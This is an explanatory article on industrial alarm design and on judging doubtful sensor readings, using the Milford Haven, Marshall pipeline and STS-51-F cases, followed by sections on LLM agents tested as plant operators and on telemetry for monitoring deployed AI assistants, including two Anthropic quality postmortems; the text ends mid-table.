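*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared graded and ordinary alarms in the simulated chemical plant of the earlier Berlin experiments. The ordinary alarm was right 43% of the time. The graded system split the same alerts into yellow warnings, which were right 29% of the time, and red alarms, which were right 88% of the time. Participants who could not check the alerts responded to about 70% of the ordinary alarms. With the graded system, they responded to 99% of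 the red alarms and 31% of the yellow warnings. They ignored more alerts in total, but most of the alerts they ignored were false.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, a later experiment by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, added a fourth stage. It divided 44 students among three systems that detected bad containers equally well and each gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. The training and the competing arithmetic task were the same as in the first Berlin experiment, and the students again had no way to check. In the table, "two-stage" means an ordinary alarm, since green counts as a stage.

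| | Two-stage | Three-stage | Four-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red alarms answered | 38 of 68 (43% right) | 16 of 16 (88% right) | 16 of 16 (88% right) |
| Amber warnings answered | – | – | 12 of 18 (50% right) |
| Yellow warnings answered | – | 12 of 52 (29% right) | 1 of 34 (18% right) |
| Needless repairs (estimate) | 22 | 10 | 9 |
| Bad containers ignored despite an alert (estimate) | 13 | 12 | 9 |

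The estimates in the last two rows assume that students could not tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour. The estimates agree with what Wiczorek and colleagues measured. Each extra stage reduced wrong decisions, and both graded systems reduced needless repairs. The number of misses did not differ significantly, and neither did performance on the arithmetic task.

The benefit of the fourth stage may not come from the extra information. The scoring counted both kinds of mistake equally, so the best policy was to answer only alerts that were right at least half the time. That policy gives about 17 wrong decisions with either three or four stages. The students with four stages came closer to it, apparently by treating yellow like green and amber like red. As the researchers pointed out, an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold might have helped them as much.

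Ignoring the yellow warnings could be a serious mistake in a real plant. With three stages, about 15 of the 29 bad containers that set off an alert produced only a yellow warning, and students answered fewer than a quarter of those warnings. Where a missed failure is much worse than a needless response, even a warning that is right 18% of the time deserves a response, so a yellow warning should lead to a quick check.

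Access to raw data makes such a check possible. Wiczorek and Manzey found that this access improved decisions with both ordinary and graded alarms. Checking reduced performance on the other task with ordinary alarms but not with graded ones, and graded alarms combined with a check gave the best results overall. But Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, found no benefit of graded over ordinary alarms once the data became harder to access.

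These experiments gave participants exact probabilities, but a plant with one real leak in ten years has to estimate them. An alarm's grade should not depend only on how far the reading has moved, because a drifting transmitter can produce as large a change as a leak. For the tank with the falling level, a low reading alone meant a 14% chance of a leak, and a low reading with an imbalance in the flow meters meant 74%. The low reading alone could trigger a yellow warning, and the two together a red alarm, even if the level had fallen by the same amount in both cases.

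### Alarm floods

The usual benchmarks for preventing an alarm flood come from EEMUA 191, a guide by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. Foord, in *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing to achieve the expected risk reduction*, gives the figures for one operator:

- fewer than one alarm every five minutes, as a long-term average
- fewer than ten alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset
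- about 80% of alarms at low priority, 15% at medium and 5% at high, with about 20 critical alarms in all.

The guide also sets a maximum rate for each priority: ten low alarms an hour, two medium ones an hour and five high ones a shift. These add up to about one alarm every five minutes, so the targets are consistent with one another. They are based on industrial practice and leave little time for checking. At ten alarms in ten minutes, an operator has one minute for each, which is enough to compare two readings on a screen but not to send somebody out with a dipstick.

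Many plants fall far short of the benchmarks. Chemical Processing's *When Alarms Stop Warning and Start Failing*, by the control-room consultant David Strobhar, describes an operator who switched on an automatic control program at a refinery's crude-oil unit. The next ten minutes brought 520 alarms, and the rate later peaked at 340 in five minutes. The event destroyed the catalyst in another unit. Lloyd's Register, which sets safety standards for ships, collected about 40 million alarm-related events in roughly 48,000 hours of records from 11 ships. That is about 14 a minute, although the count may include events other than new alarms.

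Alarm priorities do not help if designers give most alarms the same priority. Foord describes a gas platform in the Mediterranean with 6,000 alarms, 3,000 of them at top priority. Its operators said they could not tell from the priorities which alarm to deal with first.

### Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Operators spent about five hours trying to stabilise the plant before an explosion injured 26 people. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a distillation column but could not leave through the valve. It eventually escaped into the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and overfilled a drum there. A corroded pipe at the drum's outlet then broke.

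The operators could in principle have discovered that the valve was shut by comparing the flow into the column with the flow out. But HSE found that the control screens lacked the necessary overviews of the process, so the operators had to work out the comparison themselves, and the alarms came too fast for them to do so. According to HSE's full investigation report, the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. If they had shared the alarms equally and done nothing else, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm, while the check in the Berlin experiments took eight.

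Two operators who receive 25 alarms a minute cannot find out which indication is false, however good their instruments are. Fewer alarms still might not have prevented the explosion, because investigators also blamed poor maintenance, a modification that nobody had assessed for its consequences, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

### Removing alarms that need no response

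Alarm rationalisation is a review of every alarm in a plant. For each one, the reviewers record its possible causes, what the operator should do, how much time is available and what happens if nobody acts. If the operator has nothing to do, the reviewers remove the alarm or turn it into a log entry. HSE lists a defined response among its main principles of alarm management, and IChemE, the British chemical engineers' institution, includes a documented response for each alarm among the lessons of Milford Haven.

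According to Chemical Processing, 40% to 50% of the alarms on a unit without such a review need no action or duplicate another alarm. Strobhar reports that plants still resist removing them. Operators fear that they will need the alarms one day, and engineers tend to describe the worst consequence they can imagine. For example, a high level in one vessel may send liquid towards a compressor. The engineers record a wrecked compressor, a fire and deaths, although another alarm and an automatic shutdown would come first. If they assess every alarm this way, all the alarms end up with the same priority.

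These figures come from one consultant's experience, but they give a sense of scale. If the review had removed half of the alarms in the crude-oil unit, and those had sounded as often as the rest, 260 alarms would still have sounded in the first ten minutes.

A defined response can include a cross-check, such as comparing two level readings, but only if there is time. During the first Channel Tunnel fire, in 1996, the operator's written response began with checking that the alarm was not false. Foord says that this step contributed to a significant delay before the train driver learned of the fire, and that the inquiry recommended removing it.

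### Grouping and suppression

Floods occur mainly because one event sets off many alarms. If a feed pump stops, the flow, pressure and level downstream may all drop below their alarm thresholds. Grouping by common cause puts these alarms under one heading, such as "feed pump stopped". Suppression keeps an alarm from sounding for a limited time or in a particular operating state. For example, a plant might suppress the low-flow alarm while the pump is off for maintenance.

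Either method can hide a second, real loss. If the pipe beyond the pump also splits, the low-level alarm gives the operator no evidence of the split, because it would have sounded anyway after the pump stopped. Once the software has listed that alarm under the pump, nobody has a reason to investigate it.

An ungrouped flood of alarms can also hide a second loss. Foord reproduces a fictional accident, based on real events, that HSE once published. A scaffolder accidentally closes the air supply to a valve, and the reactor shuts down. More than 30 alarms a minute arrive for the next 20 minutes, and the operator silences them without reading them. When he finally opens the eight-page list, he overlooks a high-level alarm for a surge tank, halfway down the fifth page. He also does not know that a technician has left a temporary change in the software that controls the tank's vent. Gas escapes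 and ignites. Grouping would have helped him if it had cleared away only the alarms that a reactor shutdown normally causes, but grouping every alarm from those 20 minutes under "reactor shutdown" would have hidden the surge tank alarm too.

A safer method is to replace a suppressed alarm with one that allows for the known cause. Suppose a tank with a floor of 100 square metres has lost its feed but still supplies 50 cubic metres an hour. Its level should fall by 50 centimetres an hour, so the low-level alarm is no longer useful. An alarm that sounds when the level falls faster than 60 centimetres an hour would still catch a leak of more than 10 cubic metres an hour. The same method works during a planned transfer, and at Deer Park, where a ship was due to empty the leaking tank, it could have distinguished a large enough leak from the transfer.

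Each suppressed alarm also needs an end time and a place on a visible list, or people will forget it is suppressed. Foord describes a liquefied gas plant where an alarm could not sound again until somebody reset it by hand. Operators silenced annoying alarms by deliberately not resetting them, with no record or approval. At another such plant, somebody tested an automatic low-temperature shutdown and left it in the test position. Liquid at −160°C leaked into an ordinary steel pipe, and staff discovered the leak just before the pipe failed.

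### What an alarm message should contain

An alarm message can do part of the cross-check for the operator. Suppose the 100-square-metre tank is 10 metres high and filling at 200 cubic metres an hour. At 3.05 a.m. the displayed level stops at 8.80 metres. At 3.20 an alarm sounds because the reading has not changed although liquid is still flowing in.

| Element | What the message might show at 3.20 | Basis for including it |
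|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Faulty gauge likely, overflow possible | Experiments on graded alarms |
| Reading and trend | 8.80 m, rising until 3.05 and unchanged since | Engineering practice |
| Sensor status | Device reports no fault, but the gauge has stuck twice this month | Engineering practice and accident investigations |
| Independent readings | The inflow meter implies a level of about 9.30 m | Experiments on access to raw data |
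| Recent changes | Technician serviced the gauge yesterday, and no transfer out is under way | Engineering practice |
| Time left | 21 minutes to overflow, according to the inflow meter | Engineering practice |

The reading looks safe on its own, and the device status is normal. The trend and the inflow meter reveal the fault. Given the time left, the operator should stop the flow before sending anyone to inspect the gauge.

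The source of the time estimate matters. A common method divides the distance to the limit by the current rate of change:

Time left = |*L* − *y*| / |rate of change of *y*|

The formula gives no answer if the gauge is frozen, because the rate is then zero, and a wrong answer if the gauge is drifting. The program therefore has to calculate the time from a different instrument, such as the inflow meter.

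The experiments support less than the table may suggest. Manzey and colleagues found that people mostly stop ignoring unreliable alarms when they can check them, and the work on graded alarms found that people use information about likelihood. But participants had a check that was always right, and none of these experiments tested a complete message like this one. The full message would also be too long to read during an alarm flood. The first line could show only the tank, the likely problem and the time left, and operators could click to see the rest.

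### AI agents that respond to plant alarms

Language models can read long alarm lists quickly, so engineers have begun to test them as plant operators. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated a chemical plant with 22 alarms and let AI agents start spare pumps and change operating targets. In five of the 20 scenarios, a pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low.

The reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar. When the faulty sensor reads low, the control system closes the hydrogen vent to bring the reading back to 3.0 bar, which pushes the true pressure towards 4.2 bar. The high-pressure alarm uses the same false reading, so operators cannot rely on it to sound. Without intervention, the plant shut itself down about three hours later.

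A statistical monitor detected the sensor fault within a minute, because the pressure reading no longer fitted the others. Identifying the cause was harder. The model GPT-5 nano ranked a true fault first in 15 of the 20 scenarios, the larger GPT-5 mini in 18, and a program that used fixed rules in 14. Many of the errors involved faults with similar early symptoms, such as a biased pressure sensor and a partly blocked vent. All three methods included a true fault in their top three guesses in every scenario. But half of the scenarios contained two or three faults, and naming one of them counted as a success, so the score does not measure how often a diagnosis missed a second loss.

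Without agents, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. With three of the four models that chose actions, the number fell to between five and eight in most configurations. One configuration required the agent to record that it had verified the relevant measurement before it changed a target. This configuration reduced stops from 13 to seven for the weakest model but raised them from seven to eight for another. Vyas and Mercangöz did not test the verification step separately and ran each combination only once.

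An agent can also make a real loss worse. When a drum was leaking, one agent lowered the drum's target level, so the control system drew off more liquid. The plant stopped about 23 minutes into the run, compared with 46 when nobody intervened. In further trials, giving the agents operating manuals and descriptions of the process did not consistently improve their choices.

The simulation was easier than a real plant in two ways. The automatic shutdown system used the true pressure, so the faulty sensor could never disable it the way the stuck gauge disabled alarms at Buncefield. The simulated clock also stopped while an agent decided what to do. Decisions took 8 to 405 seconds on average, depending on the model and the checks. At the alarm rate of the last 11 minutes at Milford Haven, about 170 new alarms would arrive in 405 seconds.

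## Deciding what to do before the cause is known

Operators often have to decide whether to stop a plant before anyone knows if the fault is in the plant or in the sensor. Many companies write rules for this decision in advance. Enbridge, a Canadian pipeline company, had such a rule in 2010, but its staff still pumped oil into a broken pipe for an hour and a half because they thought they knew why the alarms were sounding.

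### When stopping is worth the cost

Let *p* be the probability of a real loss. C_stop is the harm done by stopping when nothing is wrong, and C_miss is the extra harm done by continuing when the loss is real.

- Expected cost of stopping = (1 − *p*) × C_stop
- Expected cost of carrying on = *p* × C_miss

Stopping is the better choice when carrying on has the higher expected cost. Rearranging gives a threshold for *p*:

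Stop if *p* > C_stop / (C_stop + C_miss)

The tank with the low level reading had a 14% probability of leaking. If ignoring a leak is 50 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the threshold for stopping is 1/51, or about 2%, so the operator should stop. If ignoring a leak is only 3 times as bad, the threshold is 25%, and stopping at once is not justified.

Given the probability of a leak, the operator needs to know only how many times worse an ignored leak is than an unnecessary stop, and a rough estimate is often enough. At a probability of 14%, stopping is better whenever an ignored leak is more than about six times as bad. An operator who believes it is between 20 and 200 times as bad can stop without a more exact figure.

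### What a check is worth

The operator can also keep the tank in use while checking whether the flow meters balance. In the earlier example, this check found an imbalance in 90% of leaks and 5% of transmitter faults. The table compares the harm from each choice, using one unnecessary stop as the unit. Its last row assumes that the check adds no harm, and that a leak does harm at a steady rate for 24 hours, after which someone would find it anyway.

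| | Ignored leak costs 3 | Ignored leak costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Carry on without checking | 0.41 | 6.8 |
| Check, then stop only if there is an imbalance (no harm from waiting) | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Longest wait for which checking first is still best | 21 hours | 32 minutes |

When an ignored leak costs 3, the check removes most of the expected cost and is worth running even if the result takes most of a day. When an ignored leak costs 50, the check saves little compared with stopping at once, because it misses one leak in ten, and a half-hour delay cancels that saving.

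Where a plant can stop and restart cheaply, the operator can also stop first and check afterwards. An unnecessary stop then wastes only the time the check takes, which lowers the threshold for stopping further. This works only if nobody restarts the plant before the check is complete.

### The rupture at Marshall, Michigan

Enbridge operated its Line 6B, a 30-inch oil pipeline across Michigan, from a control centre in Edmonton, Alberta. At 5.58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, the line broke open in a wetland near Marshall. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), reconstructs the next 17 hours from recorded data, phone transcripts and interviews.

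The rupture came in the last minute of a planned shutdown, when operators expect pressures to fluctuate. Three alarms from the Marshall pumping station appeared almost together, and two cleared within five seconds before returning. By 6.03 the leak-detection software, which compares measured flows with a model's predictions, had raised its most serious alarm. An analyst specialising in the software attributed it to column separation, a gap of vapour that forms where the pressure is too low to keep the oil liquid. The alarm cleared within minutes, as it always did when the oil stopped flowing, but the pressure at Marshall stayed at zero.

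At about 8 p.m., a new shift took over. Staff handed over by word of mouth, and the new operator and one of the new shift leads later said nobody had told them about the leak alarm.

The operator restarted the line at 4.04 a.m., and the leak alarm returned eight minutes later. A second analyst also blamed column separation. After the line had run for more than ten minutes with almost no pressure beyond Marshall, a shift lead and the analyst told the operator to keep pumping. Another shift lead estimated that filling the gap would take about 20 minutes. The operator told a colleague at the Sarnia terminal, at the far end of the line, that the pipe had either drained or was leaking. By 5 a.m. he was pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. He shut the line down at 5.03.

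At 6.35 a shift lead called the on-call supervisor. The analyst told them that the alarm was "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation, and the supervisor advised trying again. The line ran from 7.20 to 7.52, but the pressure beyond Marshall never rose above 4 pounds per square inch. The operator told staff at Sarnia, "Something about this feels wrong."

An operator on the next shift reviewed the recorded data and noticed the previous evening's sudden pressure drop. At 10.16 a shift lead asked the regional manager in Chicago whether to send somebody to walk the line. The manager didn't think so. He said that nobody had phoned, and that in such good weather somebody would have noticed and smelled a rupture. He had no objection to the control centre starting the line a third time.

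Residents had been reporting the smell to the emergency services since 9.25 the previous evening. Firefighters had searched with instruments for flammable gas, found nothing and gone back to their station. Nobody had called Enbridge. At 11.17 a gas utility worker rang the control centre to report oil in a creek, and staff began closing valves within a minute or so.

The pipe released an estimated 843,444 gallons. Operators pumped in about 81% of that, 683,436 gallons, during the two restarts. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and by July 2012 the cleanup had cost more than $767 million.

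### An explanation that also fitted a rupture

Column separation was a reasonable first guess. One analyst said it accounted for three of the five calls in a typical shift, and few of the staff had ever seen a real rupture. But oil escaping from a broken pipe also leaves a gap in the column. The software would have shown column separation whether or not the line had ruptured, so the staff could learn almost nothing from it about which had happened.

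The operators had other information that distinguished column separation from a leak. Column separation usually occurs at high points, and the land around Marshall is fairly flat. In the previous year, the control centre had attributed only three leak alarms on Line 6B to column separation, none of them near Marshall. Under Enbridge's procedures, operators were to treat the line as leaking if the volumes going in and coming out differed by more than 10%. Sarnia had received less than a fifth of the 396,000 gallons that an hour's pumping would supply.

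The shift lead's estimate of how long pumping would take was also a good test for column separation, but nobody used it as one. A vapour gap has a limited size, so pumping should fill it and the pressure should then rise. When the estimated time passed without a rise in pressure, column separation became much less likely. The supervisor and the analyst instead concluded that the gap must be larger than they had thought and needed more oil.

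Calling the alarm "false" was particularly harmful because it meant that there was no leak, whereas an "unreliable" alarm should leave the operator about as uncertain as before. Under the company's flowchart, analysts were supposed to report that the software was unreliable when it showed vapour in the pipe, and to leave the decision to the operator. The NTSB concluded that the analyst had become the team's leader in practice. The supervisor had the authority to refuse a restart but lacked the technical knowledge to question the analyst.

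Even somebody who was 95% sure of column separation should have waited for an inspection. The line was already stopped, so waiting would only have delayed the restart. Suppose, for illustration, that the delay would have cost $1 million and that pumping into a rupture would have added $100 million in damage. Waiting is then the better choice whenever the chance of a leak is above about 1%, and here it was still 5%. An inspection would not have been difficult to arrange. Enbridge had a maintenance shop in Marshall, and one of its employees confirmed the spill 24 minutes after the gas worker's call, though a search at night, without a report of oil in a creek, would have taken longer.

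### Why the ten-minute rule failed

Enbridge had made a similar mistake in March 1991, when another of its pipelines ruptured at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, and spilled 1.7 million gallons. Staff in the Edmonton control centre attributed the signals to column separation and instrument error, and kept pumping for more than an hour. The company then adopted a rule requiring operators to shut down and isolate a line if they could not explain an abnormal pressure or flow within ten minutes.

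The wording left a gap because the rule applied only while the reading was unexplained, and column separation counted as an explanation even without evidence. A separate procedure set a ten-minute limit for column separation, but in May 2010 the company had circulated a draft that started the ten minutes only after the estimated time needed to fill the pipe. A shift lead used this draft during the first restart, although he knew nobody had approved it. One operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the limit.

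Another procedure directed operators towards the harmless explanation. It required them to follow the instructions for column separation if a section of pipe failed to hold enough pressure during a shutdown, even though a ruptured section also fails to hold pressure.

The rule also did little for a line that was already stopped. On the first evening, the alarms met the company's criteria for an immediate shutdown and emergency calls to field staff, but the shutdown was already under way, and nobody made the calls. Each restart then reset the ten-minute limit. The two restarts lasted 59 and 32 minutes. If staff had kept to the limit both times, they would have pumped for 20 minutes instead of 91. At a constant rate, that would still have sent about 150,000 gallons into the broken pipe. Inspecting the line before the first restart could have prevented any pumping into the break during the restarts.

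Managers relied on the rule to limit the size of any spill. In its emergency plan for the line, Enbridge assumed that control centre staff would recognise a leak and close the valves within eight minutes.

### How often control rooms find leaks first

The regional manager expected the public to report a rupture, and the public often does. *Leak Detection Study* (Shaw, Phillips and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US pipeline regulator, analysed the accident reports that operators filed between January 2010 and early July 2012. The table counts only releases along the routes of pipelines carrying oil and other hazardous liquids, not those inside company sites. The larger releases are those from the pipe wall or its seam that exceeded the average of 29,230 gallons.

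| Who or what first identified the release | All 197 releases | 28 larger releases |
|---|---|---|
| Control room (controller, instruments or leak software) | 33 (17%) | 13 (46%) |
| Other company staff, contractors and patrols | 52 (26%) | 7 (25%) |
| Public or emergency services | 59 (30%) | 8 (29%) |
| Somebody who damaged the pipe, a pressure test, or other | 21 (11%) | 0 |
| No answer | 32 (16%) | 0 |

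Being first to identify a leak is a stricter test than helping to detect it. Control-system data helped to detect 43 of the 152 releases where the system was working (28%), and leak software helped with 17 of 86 (20%). The study's summary also calls the systems the "leak identifier" in these cases, so the two measures are easy to confuse.

The American Petroleum Institute and the Association of Oil Pipe Lines objected to a draft of the study, arguing that small spills dominate the overall figure and make leak detection look worse than it is (API/AOPL, 2012). Instruments and software, not counting controllers, were first to identify 12% of all releases but 39% of the larger ones. The associations also noted that the reporting form does not cover leak detection for the smallest spills. Leaving out the 32 reports with no answer raises the control rooms' share from 17% to 20%.

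The associations are right about size, since no flow meter can register a leak of a few gallons. But the 46% is not a detection rate for ruptures either, because whether a rupture counts as large depends partly on how quickly the control room catches it. One caught early may release too little oil to count. The associations also complained that the researchers had interviewed only nine of about 350 companies that operate liquid pipelines. The small sample weakens the study's account of industry practice but does not affect the accident counts.

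The Marshall rupture is the largest release in the data. The accident report listed its leak software as not functional, but the software had raised alarms during the shutdown and both restarts. Figures like these therefore cannot separate leaks that set off no alarm from leaks whose alarms people dismissed, and better sensors would help only with the first kind. Shaw and colleagues noted that in several of the larger releases, procedures may have allowed controllers to ignore alarms or restart pumps. An earlier NTSB study of 13 liquid pipeline accidents between 1992 and 2004 found that controllers were slow to recognise the leak in ten.

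The manager's argument depends on how likely somebody is to phone the company within 16 hours of a rupture, and the accident reports do not include that figure. A lack of calls is good evidence against a rupture only if a report from the public would reach the control room. At Marshall, people noticed the smell within hours, but they called the emergency services, which did not pass the information on to the company.

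### The engine that should have kept running

On Space Shuttle flight STS-51-F, the mistake was shutting down an engine. Challenger lifted off on 29 July 1985 with three main engines. According to the *STS 51 F National Space Transportation System Mission Report*, both temperature readings from a high-pressure pump on engine 1 were above the shutdown limit 5 minutes and 43 seconds into the flight, and the engine shut down early. NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985), an article in its staff newsletter, reports that engineers reviewed the data and concluded that the sensors, not the engine, had probably failed.

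Another sensor then failed on engine 3. Jenny Howard, who was monitoring the engines in Mission Control, judged that the sensors were at fault and recommended that the crew switch off the automatic shutdown limits. Engine 3 kept running, and Challenger reached a lower orbit than planned and completed its mission. The Los Angeles Times' *Longstanding Problem Caused Engine Shutdown Last Month* reports that NASA had discovered the sensor's faults two years earlier, but an improved version was not ready until the next launch, in late August.

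How likely a high reading must be to be true before an engine should be shut down depends on the harm each mistake would do, which helps explain why the same kind of reading called for different responses. With three engines running that late in the climb, the shuttle could lose one and still reach orbit, whereas an overheating pump might destroy the vehicle. An unnecessary shutdown was therefore much less harmful than a missed fault, so a low threshold made sense. With only two engines left, losing another could also have been fatal. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. By then a high reading was also less likely to be true, because sensors of the same type had just failed on another engine.

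Howard and the Marshall analyst both decided that an alarming indication was unreliable, but only Howard was right. She had seen the same type of sensor fail minutes earlier. The Marshall analyst had good reason to doubt the leak software, but the pressure readings and delivered volumes also pointed to a leak, and his doubts about the software did not apply to them. Howard also could not stop the engine, inspect it and restart it, whereas Enbridge could have kept its pipeline shut for as long as an inspection took.

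One good outcome does not show that overriding a shutdown limit is generally safe. If the pump had really been overheating, the same decision might have destroyed the shuttle.

### Writing a rule for doubtful readings

The events at Marshall suggest what a rule needs to cover when nobody yet knows the cause of an alarm.

| Part of the rule | What happened at Marshall | A stronger version |
|---|---|---|
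| Safe default | Staff restarted the line on schedule with the pressure at zero | The line stays stopped and its valves stay closed until somebody rules out a leak |
| Time limit | Each restart began a new ten minutes, and a draft procedure added more | The time runs from the first abnormal reading, and a new explanation or a restart does not reset it |
| Evidence before restart | The analyst's opinion was enough | Staff need a result that would be different if there were a leak, such as an inspection on site |
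| Authority to stop | Operators had it, but their doubts did not prevent the second restart | Anyone on the team can stop the line or block a restart |
| Handover record | Staff handed over by word of mouth and did not mention the leak alarm | A written list shows every alarm whose cause nobody has confirmed, including those that have cleared |

The safe default depends on the system and can change during operation. Stopping is almost always the safe default for an oil pipeline, but a shuttle that has already lost an engine may be safer keeping the others running. Designers should therefore work out the default for each operating state in advance, when they have time to compare the consequences.

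Restarting also requires stronger evidence than stopping. An operator should be able to stop the line on suspicion alone, because the harm from stopping is usually small and temporary. A restart after an unexplained alarm can do far more damage, so a supervisor should approve one only on the basis of new evidence. Before the second restart at Marshall, the staff had learned nothing that made a leak less likely, and the failure of the first restart had made one more likely.

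After the accident, Enbridge introduced written procedures for handovers, prohibited staff from overriding approved procedures and gave on-call managers set questions to ask. It also told its analysts to report only whether an alarm was valid, which keeps them from recommending a restart. But they need a way to report that they cannot tell, and under the rule, that answer should count as a possible leak. Enbridge had trained operators, analysts and supervisors separately, so the NTSB recommended training them together, as airlines train their crews.

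These proposals are based mainly on accident investigations, which can show where a rule failed but not how often a stricter rule would shut down an intact pipeline.

### What unnecessary stops cost

A company that sets its threshold at 2% accepts up to 49 unnecessary stops for each real loss it catches. Each stop delays deliveries and can do harm. Line 6B broke about a minute after the operator raised the pressure at a valve as part of the shutdown. The cracks in its wall had grown through corrosion and repeated changes in pressure, and every stop and restart adds another change. Restarting can also be dangerous, as when the Texas City tower overfilled during a startup.

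An over-sensitive leak detector can also cause operators to miss a real leak, because repeated false alarms make them less likely to believe a true one (the cry-wolf effect). API/AOPL warned of this. The industry has an interest in avoiding stricter standards, but the warning is consistent with what happened at Marshall and with the laboratory experiments on alarms that people cannot check.

The cost therefore depends on which alarms lead to a stop. In 2010 Enbridge's analysts received an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls about leak alarms per 12-hour shift, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year. A rule that required stopping the line and sending an inspector for each call would have cost more than a billion dollars a year, assuming $1 million each time, and staff would soon have found ways around it.

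A narrower rule would have been much cheaper. On Line 6B, the control centre had attributed only three leak alarms to column separation in the year before the rupture. Inspecting the line after each one would have cost $3 million a year on the same assumption. If an inspection could have saved half of the $767 million cleanup cost, the rule would have broken even with one such accident in about 130 years.

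## How telemetry misleads the operators of deployed AI systems

When an AI assistant starts to fail, it usually keeps answering at normal speed and without error codes, but its answers get worse. Its operator has to detect the decline through indirect readings, which can themselves be wrong.

### Following one request

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) divides what operators monitor into five layers: data preparation, the model, the agent's plans and tools, the servers, and the application. The table follows a request through a similar sequence in a shop's AI assistant that answers customers' questions about their orders and can issue refunds. Routing, the choice of server and model version, has its own row.

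| Step | What the operator measures | Real loss | Measurement fault that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Age of the order records that the assistant receives | The order database has stopped updating | The records are current, but the program that stamps them with the time has stopped |
| Routing | Share of requests that reach each group of servers | Requests go to servers with the wrong settings | New servers report under another group's name |
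| Model | Scores that an AI judge gives to a sample of answers | A new model version answers worse | The judge has changed and gives the same answers lower scores |
| Tools | Share of refund requests that succeed | The payment system rejects valid refunds | The refunds go through, but the log loses the confirmations |
| Application | Share of customers who click "solved" | Fewer customers get their problem solved | An app update has moved the button out of sight |

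A real loss early in the sequence usually affects later readings too. If the order database stops updating, the assistant quotes old delivery dates and fewer customers click "solved", whereas a broken time stamp changes only one chart. An operator who sees one bad reading can therefore check the later ones before deciding what to do.

This cross-check fails if a later sensor relies on the same bad data. An AI judge that compares the answer with the order record will approve last week's delivery date if it and the assistant both have last week's record. A single score for the whole answer also doesn't show why the answer is poor. Naveed and colleagues point out that a poor answer may come from a missing document, an irrelevant one, or a good one that the model misused, so operators need to score the search and the answer separately.

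### Three bugs in the servers, August–September 2025

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the models. All three were active in the last days of August. (A token is a word or part of a word, and a model writes by choosing one token after another.)

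| Bug | Effect | Start | Models and end dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4, with a fix from 4 September that took two weeks to reach every platform |
| Corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 25 August | Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September |
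| Faulty token selection | The software sometimes dropped the most likely next token | 26 August | Haiku 3.5 until 4 September, possibly Opus 3 until 12 September and some Sonnet 4 requests |

Misrouting at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally sent more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with a change that looked ordinary.

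The share of misrouted requests understates how many people were affected. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Routing was also "sticky", so later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones. Suppose 1% of messages are misrouted in 1,000 conversations of 20 messages each. If each message is routed independently, about 180 conversations contain at least one misrouted message, usually just one. If routing is completely sticky, ten conversations are misrouted from beginning to end. A chart of misrouted messages would show 1% in both cases, but users would report very different experiences. Anthropic did receive confusing and contradictory reports.

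Comparing complaints across platforms might have narrowed the search. Customers can also reach Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two bugs affected neither. If complaints came mostly from people who used Anthropic's own service, that would have pointed to its servers rather than the model.

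Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the final result can miss errors along the way. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary even when nothing has changed.

The token-selection bug was particularly hard to reproduce. In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. The bug appeared only with certain model settings and certain numbers of requests processed together. It also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools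 were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so a successful retry was weak evidence that a user's report was wrong.

Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, which kept engineers from examining many of the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. The limits also make it harder to estimate how common a fault is, because the conversations that people submit as complaints are not a representative sample.

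### Three changes to Claude Code, March–April 2026

Half a year later, Claude Code users complained of another decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the product built around the model. Programs that called the model directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium because some users had waited so long that the screen appeared frozen. On 26 March, Anthropic made a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it do this again at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to keep final answers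 to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. Together with other changes to the system prompt, this made Claude worse at coding.

The table shows which changes were active at the same time, assuming that users received each fix on the day Anthropic released it.

| Dates in 2026 | Active changes |
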